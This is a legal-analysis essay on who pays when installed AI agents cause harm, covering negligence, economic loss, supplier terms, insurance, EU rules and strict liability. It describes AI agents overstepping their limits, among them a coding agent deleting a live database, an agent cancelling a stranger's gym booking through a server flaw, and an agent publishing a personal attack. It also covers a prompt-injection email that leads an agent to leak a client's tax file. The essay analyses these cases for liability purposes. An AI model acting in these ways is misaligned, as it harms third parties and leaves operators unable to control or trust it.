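In a prompt-injection theft, the operator will say that the thief caused the loss. American courts sometimes accepted this argument in older cases. In *Watson v. Kentucky & Indiana Bridge* (1910), a railway carelessly spilled petrol, and a man ignited it with a match. Kentucky's highest court held that the railway could be liable if he had struck the match carelessly, but not if he had struck it maliciously.

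Other courts asked whether the crime was part of the danger the defendant had created. In *Brauer v. New York Central* (1918), a train hit a wagon at a crossing, and thieves took the cargo while the driver was too stunned to guard it. The railway had put detectives on the train to protect its own freight, so it knew about the risk of theft, and the New Jersey court held it liable for the stolen goods. The English Court of Appeal ruled similarly in *Stansbie v Troman* (1948). A decorator working alone in a house went out for wallpaper and left the door unlocked, and a thief took the owner's jewellery. Theft was the risk he should have guarded against, so the thief's decision to steal didn't excuse the decorator.

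Under section 449 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a third person's act, even a crime, doesn't relieve the defendant of liability if the likelihood of that act is one of the hazards that make the defendant's conduct negligent. The third *Restatement* reaches much the same result with a test of whether the harm came from the risks that made the conduct negligent.

When a thief injures someone with a stolen vehicle, the liability of whoever left the key in it can depend on the surroundings. In *Richards v. Stanley* (1954), a car owner left the key in the ignition, and a thief took the car and injured a motorcyclist. California's Supreme Court refused to hold the owner liable. Ten years later, in *Hergenrether v. East*, the same court upheld liability when workers left a heavy truck unlocked overnight, with the key inside, in a rough neighbourhood. An agent that holds powerful logins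 and reads strangers' email is more like the truck, because the operator has put those logins where attackers are known to look.

An even closer case is *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), in which hackers stole the personal data of about 62,000 current and former employees from the computers of UPMC, a Pennsylvania healthcare company, and used some of it to file false tax returns. The state's Supreme Court allowed the employees' negligence claim to proceed, reasoning that if UPMC had stored the data as carelessly as they alleged, a theft by hackers was within the risk it had created. The court did not decide whether UPMC had been careless.

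English and Australian courts start from a rule more favourable to defendants, under which people generally owe no duty to stop strangers from committing crimes. In *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987), another Scottish appeal, vandals set fire to an empty cinema and the fire spread to neighbouring buildings. The House of Lords held that the cinema's owner wasn't liable, because it hadn't known about earlier attempts to start fires there. In *Modbury Triangle v Anzil* (2000), Australia's High Court held that a shopping centre owed no duty to protect a worker from attackers in its unlit car park. Courts in both countries recognise exceptions, including where the defendant has taken responsibility for protecting the victim.

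The taskforce's knife comparison fits operators poorly, because an operator can change an agent's permissions at any time, while a manufacturer has no control over a knife after selling it. The exception for misuse the defendant could have prevented is therefore much more relevant to operators than to the developer of a general-purpose model.

### Applying the rules to the gym agent

Suppose a court found that Andrew Bird was careless to ask about moving up the waitlist without telling his agent to change nothing yet. Victoria's Wrongs Act would still require the other gym member to prove that this carelessness was a necessary condition of the harm, and that Bird's liability should extend to that harm.

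The instruction would probably have saved the member's place. In the *ScopeBench* experiment, written limits prevented more than half of the successes that depended on breaking those limits. This held for every model tested, though the tasks were different and Bird's model wasn't included. Requiring a person to approve cancellations would support the claim even more, because a careful person who saw that the booking belonged to someone else would have refused.

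Harm can have several factual causes, so the flaw in the gym's server doesn't remove Bird's contribution. The flaw mainly helps him argue that the harm wasn't foreseeable, since few gym members would have expected such a flaw.

If the risk is described in the in-between way, the member should still win this part of the case. If the request to move up a queue was careless, it was because someone ahead might lose their place, and that is what happened. The answer could change if the alleged carelessness were the earlier decision to give the agent a gym login. The obvious risks of that decision were unwanted bookings and charges for Bird himself. Harm to a stranger through a flaw in the server is further from those risks, much as the broken toe is from the danger of a loaded gun.

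### Applying the rules to a leaked client file

Suppose an accountant lets her agent read all her email and client files and send messages without her approval. A stranger sends her an email containing a hidden instruction, and the agent sends him a client's tax file. The client says she should have approved every message to a new address.

Factual causation is fairly easy to prove, because a careful accountant who saw a tax file about to go to a stranger would have stopped it. It would be harder to prove if the client complained only that the accountant used an outdated model, because he would then need evidence that a reasonable alternative model would probably have ignored the hidden instruction. If the thief had already copied the same file with a stolen password, the agent's later message may have made no difference, and the client would be in the position of the watchman's family in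 *Barnett*.

The crime probably doesn't break the chain of causation. Emails from strangers were one of the main reasons to restrict the agent, so the risk of this kind of theft is what made the accountant's failure to restrict it careless. Like the decorator, she had also taken responsibility for someone else's property. She would have a better defence if a burglar had stolen her laptop and found the file on it, because letting the agent send email without approval, though just as careless, would have had nothing to do with the burglary.

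Other people named in the file may have a weaker claim, at least in England. In *Warren v DSG Retail* (2021), hackers took customers' data from a retailer, and the High Court threw out a customer's negligence claim. The judge saw no need for a separate duty of care where data protection law already governed the retailer's conduct. The client can rely on the accountant's professional duty to him, but she has no such relationship with an employee whose salary appears in his tax file.

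## Which losses can be recovered, and from whom?

A client whose accountant's agent deletes or leaks a file can often recover the loss, because the accountant owes the client duties in both contract and negligence. A stranger who loses only money, data or a booking usually has a much weaker claim, because negligence law mainly protects people and their physical property. An operator who pays for the damage will seldom recover much from the agent's suppliers, because their standard terms put most of the risk on the user.

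Legal writing about AI accidents usually focuses on physical injury, although Herbosch points out that such injury arises in only a small fraction of AI uses. Installed agents mostly cause other kinds of loss.

### Purely financial losses

Pure economic loss is financial loss that doesn't result from injury to the claimant or damage to their property. In the English case *Spartan Steel v Martin* (1973), contractors carelessly cut the power to a factory while it was melting metal. The factory's owner recovered £368 for the spoiled metal and £400 for the profit it would have made on that metal. It couldn't recover the £1,767 profit on four more melts that the outage prevented, because that loss didn't result from damage to its property.

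If a building manager's AI agent mistakenly turns off the power to a café's freezers, the café can claim for the spoiled food, but in negligence it probably can't claim for the sales it loses while it waits for new stock.

Judge Benjamin Cardozo gave the classic reason for the rule in *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), where a lender had relied on a careless audit. He warned of "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Courts also expect businesses to handle financial risks through contracts and insurance. These reasons are convincing when an agent takes down a service that thousands of firms use. They are weaker when it cancels one person's booking, because the loss is limited and the victim could not have negotiated with an operator they had never heard of.

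English courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial loss, but they make an exception where the defendant took responsibility for the claimant's financial interests, as a bank can when it gives a credit reference (*Hedley Byrne v Heller*, 1963). The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's draft statement on AI harms followed this approach and generally required a "special relationship" between the two, according to CMS's *UKJT consultation*. An accountant has such a relationship with her clients, but members of the same gym don't have one with each other.

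American states differ on which losses can be recovered. In *J'Aire v. Gregory* (1979), the California Supreme Court let a restaurant sue a contractor for carelessly delaying work on its premises, even though the landlord had hired him. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), the same court rejected claims by businesses that lost customers when a gas leak drove residents out of the neighbourhood.

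Australian courts ask whether the defendant knew who was at risk and whether those people could have protected themselves. In *Perre v Apand* (1999), a company supplied diseased seed potatoes to one farm, which stopped the neighbours from selling their healthy crops in Western Australia. The High Court allowed the neighbours' claim. In *Brookfield Multiplex v Owners Corporation* (2014), the court rejected a claim over building defects because the buyers could have protected themselves by contract.

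| | Client whose bookkeeper's agent destroys records | Stranger who loses a booking |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Usually has a claim, though some states confine the client to the contract | Usually no claim |
| England | Has a claim | Almost certainly no claim |
| Australia | Has a claim | Possible, if the operator knew who was at risk and they couldn't protect themselves |

The member who lost a place on the Melbourne waitlist would therefore have the strongest claim under Australian law. Andrew Bird knew that other people were ahead of him, and they could do nothing about his agent. But a missed class is mostly a disappointment, so the member may have no financial loss to claim.

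### Does deleted data count as damaged property?

If a deleted file counts as damaged property, its owner can avoid the rule on pure economic loss. One argument that it does is that deleting data physically changes the disk. The English Court of Appeal accepted a version of this argument in *R v Whiteley* (1991), when it upheld a hacker's conviction for criminal damage to a university's disks. Parliament had already narrowed that offence for later cases by creating separate computer crimes.

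Civil courts have been more reluctant to treat data as property. In *Your Response v Datateam* (2014), the Court of Appeal refused to let a contractor hold on to a customer's database until the customer paid, because nobody can possess intangible data the way they possess a parcel. The Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 confirms that English law can recognise property in things that are neither physical objects nor legal claims. It leaves the courts to decide which things qualify, so it doesn't settle the status of an ordinary spreadsheet.

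The best-known American decisions on whether data loss is property damage interpret insurance policies, and they conflict. A federal court in Arizona held in *American Guarantee v. Ingram Micro* (2000) that a power cut had physically damaged computers by erasing their settings. In *America Online v. St. Paul Mercury* (2003), a federal appeals court held that data and software aren't tangible property. New York's highest court allowed a claim for the wrongful taking of electronic records in *Thyroff v. Nationwide* (2007), but that decision doesn't establish that carelessly deleting a file damages property.

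Even the argument that wiping data physically damages the disk would fail for many third parties, because English law lets people sue for careless damage to property only if they owned or possessed it at the time (*The Aliakmon*, 1986). If a bookkeeper's agent wipes a client's accounts, the disk belongs to the bookkeeper if the accounts were on her laptop, or to the hosting company if they were in a cloud service. The client would have to show that the data itself was property, or rely on the contract with the bookkeeper.

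### Disclosed secrets

A leak leaves the original file intact, so victims usually claim for fraud losses, the cost of protecting themselves, or distress. American courts disagree about whether victims can claim purely financial losses in negligence. In *Dittman v. UPMC*, the hospital data theft case, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that the employees could, because UPMC's duty to protect their data didn't come from a contract. In *Community Bank of Trenton v. Schnuck Markets* (2018), hackers stole details of about 2.4 million payment cards from a supermarket chain, and the customers' banks sued the chain for the cost of replacing cards and refunding fraud. A federal appeals court dismissed the claims under Illinois and Missouri law, largely because contracts within the card networks already dealt with such losses.

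Victims of an agent's leak are often more like UPMC's employees than the banks, since people named in an inbox have no contract with its owner about security. They may still have trouble proving a loss. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the US Supreme Court held that people can't get damages in federal court for a mere risk of future harm. The case concerned false credit records, but judges also apply it to data breaches.

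In England, *Warren v DSG Retail* left victims of hacking relying largely on data protection law. The UK Supreme Court then held in *Lloyd v Google* (2021), under an earlier data protection statute, that people can't get compensation for losing control of their personal data unless they prove financial damage or distress. The taskforce's statement doesn't help here because, as Whittaker notes, it leaves out data protection. Australia has had a separate right to sue for serious invasions of privacy since June 2025, but the invasion must be intentional or reckless, so the right doesn't cover an operator who was merely careless.

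### When several people were careless

If the claimant was also careless, most courts reduce the damages by the claimant's share of the blame:

compensation = loss × (1 − claimant's share)

England, Australia and some American states, including California, reduce damages by the claimant's share of the blame, so a client who lost records worth $40,000 and was 25% to blame would receive $30,000. Most other states award nothing once the claimant's share reaches 50% or, in some of them, exceeds it. A few, including Virginia and Maryland, award nothing to a claimant who was at all to blame.

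Failing to keep a backup can count against the victim, depending on whose job it was. A client who pays a bookkeeper to look after her records has a good excuse for not keeping duplicates, but a company that gave the bookkeeper its only copy of a customer database has a weaker one. *AI liability*, the law firm A&O Shearman's summary of the taskforce's statement, says English courts are more likely to reduce damages in commercial cases, such as when a user ignored a supplier's warnings or failed to step in when errors first appeared.

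In the gym case, the member who lost the place did nothing careless, so there is no reason to reduce the claim. The missing check on cancellations instead affects how Bird and the software provider would divide the damages if both were liable. In England, the member could claim the whole sum from either of them, and whoever paid could then seek a contribution from the other. Victoria divides liability for property damage and economic loss at the outset. If a court valued the place at $20 and put 70% of the blame on the provider, Bird would owe $6. He would have to bring the provider into the case first, because a Victorian court generally can't assign a share to someone who isn't a party.

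The provider's failure would matter more if the provider sued Bird for the cost of investigating the cancellation, because its own carelessness would reduce what it could recover.

### What the suppliers' terms provide

Operators accept contracts with their agents' suppliers, usually without reading them. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, users decide what access, authority and instructions to give an agent, and they are responsible for what it does, including its purchases. They must also provide oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences". OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which cover individuals outside the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, limit compensation.

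Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) make users responsible for all "Actions", the company's term for things its products do on their behalf, such as operating software. Under the *Terms of Service* of Anysphere, Cursor's developer at the time of the PocketOS deletion, anyone who turns on automatic execution accepts all the risks of the code it runs, including data loss. According to its *Credits*, OpenClaw is released under the MIT licence, which provides software "as is" and without a warranty.

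| Product | Losses the supplier won't pay for | Most it will pay |
|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Indirect losses, including lost profits | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| Claude, consumer terms | Direct and indirect losses | Six months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
| ChatGPT, consumer terms | Indirect losses, including lost data and profits | Twelve months' fees or $100, whichever is greater |
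| OpenClaw | All losses | Nothing |

Someone who pays $20 a month could recover at most $120 from Anthropic or $240 from OpenAI. If the agent destroyed records worth $40,000, either amount would be less than 1% of the loss. Large customers may negotiate better terms. People who connect OpenClaw to Claude with a developer key come under Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* instead.

These limits aren't always enforceable. American courts usually uphold them between businesses. English courts can refuse to enforce unfair terms against consumers and unreasonable terms against business customers. A British consumer also has a statutory right to a remedy if digital content damages a device or other digital content and the supplier could have prevented the damage with reasonable care. Australian law guarantees due care and skill in many services, including business services that cost up to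 A$100,000, though a supplier can often limit a business customer's remedy to having the service supplied again.

These terms don't bind strangers, because a contract generally binds only the people who made it. A neighbour who never agreed to Anthropic's limit can sue Anthropic for the full loss, if negligence law recognises the claim. The operator may still have to pay, because Anthropic's consumer terms require users to cover the company's costs from claims that arise out of their use of its products, and OpenAI requires the same of businesses. A stranger could also cite OpenAI's clause on oversight as evidence that the operator knew the agent needed supervision.

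### Who would pay for the PocketOS loss?

Four companies had some control over what happened when a Cursor agent deleted PocketOS's live database. Because Railway recovered the data, the remaining losses are mainly disruption and the work of rebuilding bookings. In *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, Crane described spending a day helping customers reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and emails, and wrote that he had contacted lawyers.

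| Company | Main argument against it | Its best answer |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS, the operator | It left a powerful token where the agent could read it, and its newest separate backup was three months old | It had given the agent explicit safety rules, and Railway hadn't made the token's powers clear |
| Anysphere, maker of the agent software | It advertised guardrails against destructive commands, but the agent ran one | Users accept the risks of automatic execution |
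| Anthropic, the model's developer | It had found that Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking | It neither granted the access nor built the tool that used it |
| Railway, the host | It deleted the volume at once, on a single request | It documented this, offered narrower tokens and recovered the data |

Crane wrote that every Railway token was effectively all-powerful. Giving Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the company already offered tokens limited to a single project, but PocketOS's token covered the whole account. Abdelwahab concedes that the set-up process didn't make the right choice obvious and that the easiest route gave more access than the work required.

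Railway is also open to a claim over the deletion itself. Customers who deleted a volume through its website had 48 hours to change their minds, but a request through the API took effect immediately. Railway therefore had a suitable safeguard but hadn't applied it to the API, the route that software uses. Another customer had lost a volume on 13 April, eleven days before PocketOS did. In that customer's forum thread, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the API documentation described the deletion as permanent. If Railway knew of that loss before 24 April, a claimant could argue that it had been warned.

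American courts generally don't allow a later repair, such as Railway's new grace period for API deletions, as proof of earlier carelessness, because that would discourage repairs. PocketOS could still point to the delay that Railway's website already applied to deletions. PocketOS and Railway probably bear the largest shares of blame, since a narrower token or a delay would have prevented the loss whatever the model did. Anthropic's share is probably the smallest.

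PocketOS's contracts might prevent it from recovering those shares. Railway's *Enterprise Customer Agreement* (2026) makes customers responsible for backups, excludes liability for lost data and limits other claims to twelve months' payments, except in cases such as gross negligence. PocketOS may have had different terms. The table shows the possible effect on an invented loss of $100,000, with invented shares of blame and a Cursor subscription of $200 a month.

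| Company | Share of blame | Owed to PocketOS without the terms | Owed with the terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | 40% | – | – |
| Railway | 40% | $40,000 | Nothing for lost data, unless it was grossly negligent |
| Anysphere | 15% | $15,000 | At most $1,200 |
| Anthropic | 5% | $5,000 | Uncertain |

Anthropic's entry is uncertain because PocketOS may have used the model only through Cursor. If so, PocketOS had no contract with Anthropic. No agreed limit on liability would then apply, but PocketOS would have to sue in negligence for a mostly financial loss.

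The rental companies can sue PocketOS under their own contracts with it, whatever PocketOS agreed with Railway, though those contracts may also limit what they can recover. They have no known contract with the other three companies, and their losses were mostly financial, so negligence claims against those companies would be difficult. A traveller who arrived to find no record of a booking would normally claim from the rental company, which could then claim from PocketOS. PocketOS might have to pay its customers without being able to recover the money from its suppliers. A&O Shearman warns application developers about this risk.

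### The EU's new product liability rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud. Injured people have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it isn't as safe as people are entitled to expect.

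The directive compensates individuals for death, injury, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted data, unless the data was used for professional purposes. If a defective agent erased a family's photographs, the family could claim the cost of restoring them, but PocketOS could claim nothing for its database. Someone with a usable backup may have no loss to claim. The directive doesn't cover leaks or pure economic loss by themselves, so it wouldn't help a person whose medical letter an agent sent to a stranger.

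The manufacturer of the product or of a defective component is liable, and that could include the model's developer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative can also be liable. Someone who only installs and uses an agent isn't liable under the directive, but someone who substantially modifies one and then supplies it to others can be. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity. This exemption may protect OpenClaw's foundation, but not a company that builds OpenClaw into a paid product.

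Manufacturers can't use contract terms to exclude or limit this liability, so a $100 cap would have no effect on a valid claim for the photographs. The directive doesn't apply in England, where strict product liability generally requires AI to be part of a physical product, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). The Law Commission is reviewing that rule.

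### Insurance

An operator's existing insurance may not cover an agent's mistakes. The standard American general liability policy for businesses covers damage to tangible property, which it defines to exclude electronic data. Home insurance usually covers a householder's liability only for injury and physical damage, so it would rarely pay for a stranger's lost files.

Cyber and professional liability policies are a better match. Li's *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents* places an accidental leak of credentials under cyber insurance, and a settlement offer that an agent sends to the wrong claimant under professional liability. Li, an actuary, considers it settled that an agent's owner is responsible for its actions, but thinks how insurers should price the risk is still an open question. Agents behave unpredictably and often leave too few records to establish what happened.

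Some insurers have begun to exclude AI explicitly. Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional generative AI exclusions for general liability policies from January 2026. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies, which applies to any actual or alleged use of AI. By contrast, in 2025 the company Armilla began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for claims that arise when an AI system performs badly.

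An operator can lose even a suitable insurance policy if it misdescribed its precautions to the insurer. In 2022 the insurer Travelers sued to cancel a customer's cyber policy because the customer had overstated its use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The customer agreed to give up the policy. A business that tells its insurer that a person approves every payment, and then lets an agent pay bills unsupervised, runs the same risk.

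## Can an operator be liable without being negligent?

An operator who wasn't negligent is usually not liable, at least to strangers. Two old rules do make people pay for harm that wasn't their fault. Under vicarious liability, an employer pays for an employee's wrong. Under strict liability, people who engage in certain dangerous activities or keep dangerous animals pay for the harm that results. Neither rule fits an installed agent well, and computer-crime laws require more than carelessness. Legal writers and state legislators have proposed wider liability, but mostly for developers.

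### Why an agent isn't an employee in law

Vicarious liability requires a relationship, normally employment, and a wrong that the employee committed in the course of the job. An AI agent isn't a legal person, so it can't owe a duty of care or commit a legal wrong for which the operator could be vicariously liable. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) treats a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, even when it malfunctions unexpectedly.

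Courts could extend vicarious liability to cover AI agents, but Australian courts are unlikely to. In *Bird v DP* (2024), the High Court refused to hold a Catholic diocese vicariously liable for a priest's abuse because he wasn't its employee. English courts extend vicarious liability to some relationships that resemble employment, but the wrongdoer still has to be a person.

Under the ordinary rule, an employer is liable when an employee is careless with an agent. If a bookkeeper at an accountancy firm connects an agent to clients' files without proper restrictions, the firm is liable even if its managers took every reasonable precaution. For companies, this is probably the most common way to be liable without being at fault. The rule doesn't help people harmed by the agent of a hobbyist or a sole trader with no employees.

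Contracts can also bind an operator who wasn't careless. A human agent's deal binds the person they represent if that person authorised it or behaved in a way that made it look authorised. Sebastian Heyneman's software agent agreed to an expensive sponsorship at Davos that he hadn't asked for. Yao reports that the organisers threatened to bar him when he said he couldn't pay, and that he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao thinks a general request for access shouldn't authorise a five-figure commitment. The other side could reply that Heyneman made the deal look authorised by letting the agent negotiate for him.

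### Detours and frolics

An employer isn't liable for everything an employee does. In *Joel v Morison* (1834), a servant driving his master's cart knocked down a pedestrian on a street where his work didn't require him to be. The judge told the jury that the master was liable if the servant had made a detour while on his master's business, but not if he was on "a frolic of his own".

Yao applies this distinction to AI agents. He would have a court examine the log of the harmful step and ask four questions:

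1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the permissions the agent had?
4. Was it irreversible, legally significant or likely to affect other people, and did the agent take it without asking?

If the agent's step was unconnected to the user's goal, it counts as a frolic, so the user isn't responsible and the developer is strictly liable for a defective design. If the step was an unauthorised way of reaching the user's goal, Yao's comparison with an independent contractor applies, and the user usually isn't liable either.

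Employment cases can lead to the opposite result. In *Limpus v London General Omnibus* (1862), a bus driver pulled across the road to block a rival's bus and overturned it. His employer had forbidden this in writing but was still liable, because he was doing his job, though in a forbidden way. The gym agent did something similar when it cancelled another member's place to move Andrew Bird up the waitlist. If a human employee had done that for Bird, a court would probably have called it at most a detour, a minor departure from the job that leaves the employer liable.

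So the outcome depends on whether an agent is more like an employee or a contractor. Yao prefers the contractor comparison because the user chooses the goal and the agent chooses the method. But the operator of a program like OpenClaw can rewrite its standing instructions, watch each step and switch it off, which is more control than most clients have over a builder. The agent is therefore closer to an employee if control is the test.

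Another of Yao's cases shows how hard it is to separate operator liability from negligence. In February 2026, a software maintainer named Shambaugh reported that an agent in an OpenClaw-style set-up had published a personal attack on him after its code contribution was rejected. The agent's operator had reportedly let it find bugs, propose fixes and write a blog with little supervision, and hadn't read the post. Yao would judge the operator's liability by how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they disregarded signs of trouble, which is much the same as what a court would consider in an ordinary negligence case.

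### When has software done something wrong?

Any form of vicarious liability for agents requires a way to decide when an agent has behaved wrongly. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), sees little difficulty with deliberate wrongs, because an agent that takes steps towards a goal has an intention in the relevant sense. He thinks it is much harder to decide when software has been negligent.

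One suggested test, comparing the agent's error rate with that of competent people, is unreliable when those people rely on the same model. If nearly all doctors use one model to diagnose an illness, their error rate is largely the model's own, so the model will always seem competent. For a general-purpose agent, there may be nothing suitable to compare it with. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a household assistant that malfunctions and burns the house down. The assistant's job has no obvious human equivalent.

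One advantage of vicarious liability would be that it could cover purely financial losses. Suppose an operator tells an agent to keep an online shop profitable, and the agent defrauds a customer. A negligence claim may fail because negligence law seldom covers such losses, but fraud law does. If a court could attribute the agent's fraud to the operator or developer, the customer would have a claim. This could matter a great deal for installed agents, since much of the harm they cause is financial.

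Ramakrishnan would close this gap within negligence law. He wants courts to recognise that developers have a duty to take care not to release agents whose actions would be crimes or deliberate wrongs if a person committed them. That would help the defrauded customer sue a careless developer, but it wouldn't by itself give the customer a claim against the operator.

### Explosives, reservoirs and dogs

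People can be liable without being negligent when an activity stays dangerous however carefully they carry it out. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine, and the House of Lords held the reservoir's owners liable although they hadn't been careless themselves. American courts apply a similar rule to activities such as blasting. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* limits it to uncommon activities that create a highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone takes reasonable care. English courts now confine the *Rylands* rule to exceptional dangers that escape from land, and Australia's High Court merged it into negligence in *Burnie Port Authority v General Jones* (1994).

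In most American states, someone who keeps a wild animal is strictly liable for the physical harm it does. The owner of a domestic animal is strictly liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that it had a dangerous tendency unusual for its kind. England's Animals Act 1971 is broadly similar. Australian states differ, and New South Wales abolished its old strict liability rule in 1977, though dog owners there are still strictly liable for many attacks.

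| Feature of an installed agent | Abnormally dangerous activity | Dangerous animal |
|---|---|---|
| Some risk remains despite reasonable care | Matches | Matches |
| It acts by itself and is hard to predict | Not required | Matches |
| The operator may know of an earlier accident | Not required | Matches |
| Many people use one | Doesn't match | Makes it harder to call a tendency unusual |
| It mostly harms data, money or bookings | Doesn't match | Doesn't match |

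The rule on dangerous activities fits an operator better than a developer in one respect. Ramakrishnan notes that courts have generally refused to apply the rule to people who sell dangerous things rather than use them. But he also expects powerful models to spread, which will make it harder to call them uncommon. An agent that sorts email is already too common for the rule, and the harm it does is rarely physical.

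The comparison with animals is better because it takes account of what the owner knew. An agent that has already messaged strangers resembles a dog that has already bitten someone. However, an agent shares its model with thousands of others. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes took risky actions without asking, so an operator could say that such behaviour is normal for agents using that model, just as some behaviour is normal for a breed of dog.

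That defence would be weaker under England's Animals Act 1971. In *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003), horses panicked, escaped from their field and caused a road accident. The House of Lords held their owners liable, although they hadn't been careless, because the Act covers dangerous behaviour that is normal for a species only in particular circumstances, such as bolting when frightened. An agent that breaks rules mainly when they block its goal is dangerous in much the same way, but the Act applies only to animals, and judges can't extend it to software.

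### What must a prosecutor prove?

Cancelling a stranger's booking through a flaw in a server can be a crime if a person does it deliberately. The main American law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, and Australia's federal offences are in its Criminal Code. In both countries, the prosecutor has to prove what the accused person intended or knew.

| Offence | Conduct | Required state of mind |
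|---|---|---|
| US, unauthorised access | Obtaining information from a computer without authorisation, or beyond it | Intended the unauthorised access |
| US, damage by command | Sending a command that damages data or a system | Knew of the command and intended the damage |
| US, reckless damage | Causing damage through unauthorised access | Intended the access and was reckless about the damage |
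| Australia, section 478.1 | Access to, or modification of, restricted data | Intended it and knew it was unauthorised |
| Australia, section 477.2 | Unauthorised modification of data | Knew it was unauthorised and was reckless about impairing the data |

Another American offence covers damage that the person neither intended nor foresaw, but it still requires deliberate unauthorised access. Recklessness under the Australian code also requires more than carelessness, because the person must be aware of a substantial risk and take it without justification.

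In Australia, it is a weak defence for an operator to say that the agent did the hacking, because a person "causes" unauthorised access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, and giving the agent a login and a goal might be enough. The operator has a much stronger argument that they lacked the required state of mind. The law firm Sparke Helmore, writing about the break-ins during OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests, warns that intention could be difficult to prove where an AI model acted of its own accord or outside its parameters.

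Krook proposes strict liability for commonly known risks, which would lower this bar for users, but those who knowingly bypass an agent's safeguards would face offences based on intent. He would also hold people strictly liable if an agent hires them to carry out part of a crime and they ignore a commonly known risk.

### Asking for a booking and keeping the benefit

An operator who asks an agent only to make a booking commits none of the offences in the table if the agent cancels someone else's booking, because he neither intended the cancellation nor knew about it. Having read that agents sometimes overstep doesn't amount to knowing that this one would make an unauthorised change. On the reported facts, Andrew Bird is in this position, since he told the agent to reverse the cancellation when he learned of it.

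Suppose another operator learns that his agent has removed someone from a waitlist, says nothing and takes the class. This is worse behaviour, but it probably isn't one of these offences either. They cover accessing or changing data, not benefiting from the result later, and they require a guilty state of mind at the time of the access or change.

A prosecutor in England might cite *R v Miller* (1983). A man fell asleep with a lit cigarette, woke to find his mattress smouldering and moved to another room. The House of Lords upheld his conviction for arson because he had accidentally created the danger and then done nothing about it. But the fire was still spreading when he woke, whereas a cancellation is complete as soon as the server records it.

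If the silent operator tells the agent to repeat the exploit, he now intends the change and knows he has no right to make it, so the agent is his tool. The same may be true if he leaves a scheduled task running that he knows will repeat the exploit. Avoiding the logs may not protect him either, because American courts sometimes treat people as knowing a fact if they believed it was very probably true and deliberately avoided confirming it.

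Bookings beyond the gym's time limit are a harder case. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because that part of the computer wasn't off limits to him. It left open whether written rules can put something off limits, or only technical barriers. An operator who knowingly books too far ahead could argue that the server allowed it. He would have more trouble defending himself if he cancelled another member's booking, because members have no right to change each other's bookings.

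Victims can also sue under the American Act, but usually only if losses reach $5,000 within a year. A software provider's investigation could cost that much, but a lost gym place wouldn't. The provider would still have to prove the same state of mind that a prosecutor would have to prove.

In agency law, someone who knowingly accepts the benefit of an unauthorised act can become responsible for it as if they had authorised it. This doctrine, called ratification, seems to describe the silent operator well, but a claimant could use it only by analogy because it applies to acts by another person.

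### Should operators pay even when they were careful?

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post written shortly after OpenAI announced the Hugging Face attack, proposes that anyone who deploys an AI, including a private individual running an open model at home, should be liable as if they had acted themselves. The post argues that regulation works best when it puts full responsibility on the party most able to prevent the harm, who then has a reason to reduce it instead of producing paperwork to show they weren't to blame. With an installed agent, however, no single party is best placed to prevent every kind of harm, because the operator can restrict the agent's access but only the developer can retrain the model.

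The English case *Powell v Fall* (1880) supports making the user pay. Sparks from a steam traction engine burned a haystack, and the court held the engine's owner liable without proof of carelessness. In a passage that Ramakrishnan quotes, the court said that someone who uses a dangerous machine "should pay for the damage which it occasions", and that if the machine can't earn enough to cover the damage, its use should stop.

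In theory, strict liability and negligence give an operator the same reason to take worthwhile precautions. They differ in how they affect the decision to use an agent at all. Take the invented bookkeeper who spends $250 a year to run her agent under a separate account. After this precaution, her clients still face an expected loss of $200 a year. Under negligence law she doesn't have to pay for that loss, because she took reasonable care. Under strict liability she does. If the agent is worth V dollars a year to her before these costs, she will use it when

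V > 250 under negligence

V > 250 + 200 under strict liability

Suppose V is $400. Under negligence she uses the agent, although it costs her and her clients $450 in total. Under strict liability she would give it up, which is the better result. Now suppose the clients also get $100 worth of faster service that she can't charge them for. The agent's total value is then $500, more than it costs, but under strict liability she would still give it up.

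General-purpose models benefit many people who pay their developers little or nothing. Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability for developers is that, if they had to pay for every harm, they might withhold useful abilities, such as answering questions about safe doses of medicine. He thinks liability has probably driven some vaccines off the market in the same way. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours strict liability, has suggested subsidising useful AI. Ramakrishnan replies that even with a general subsidy, developers would still have a reason to block particular answers that might lead to a lawsuit.

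The objection is weaker for operators, because they usually receive most of the benefit themselves. An agent that answers a consultant's email mainly saves the consultant time, while the people who write to her share the risk. One could therefore consistently support negligence for developers and strict liability for operators. The best argument against strict liability for operators is practical, since a hobbyist may have no suitable insurance and too little money to pay, and can't correct the model that caused the harm.

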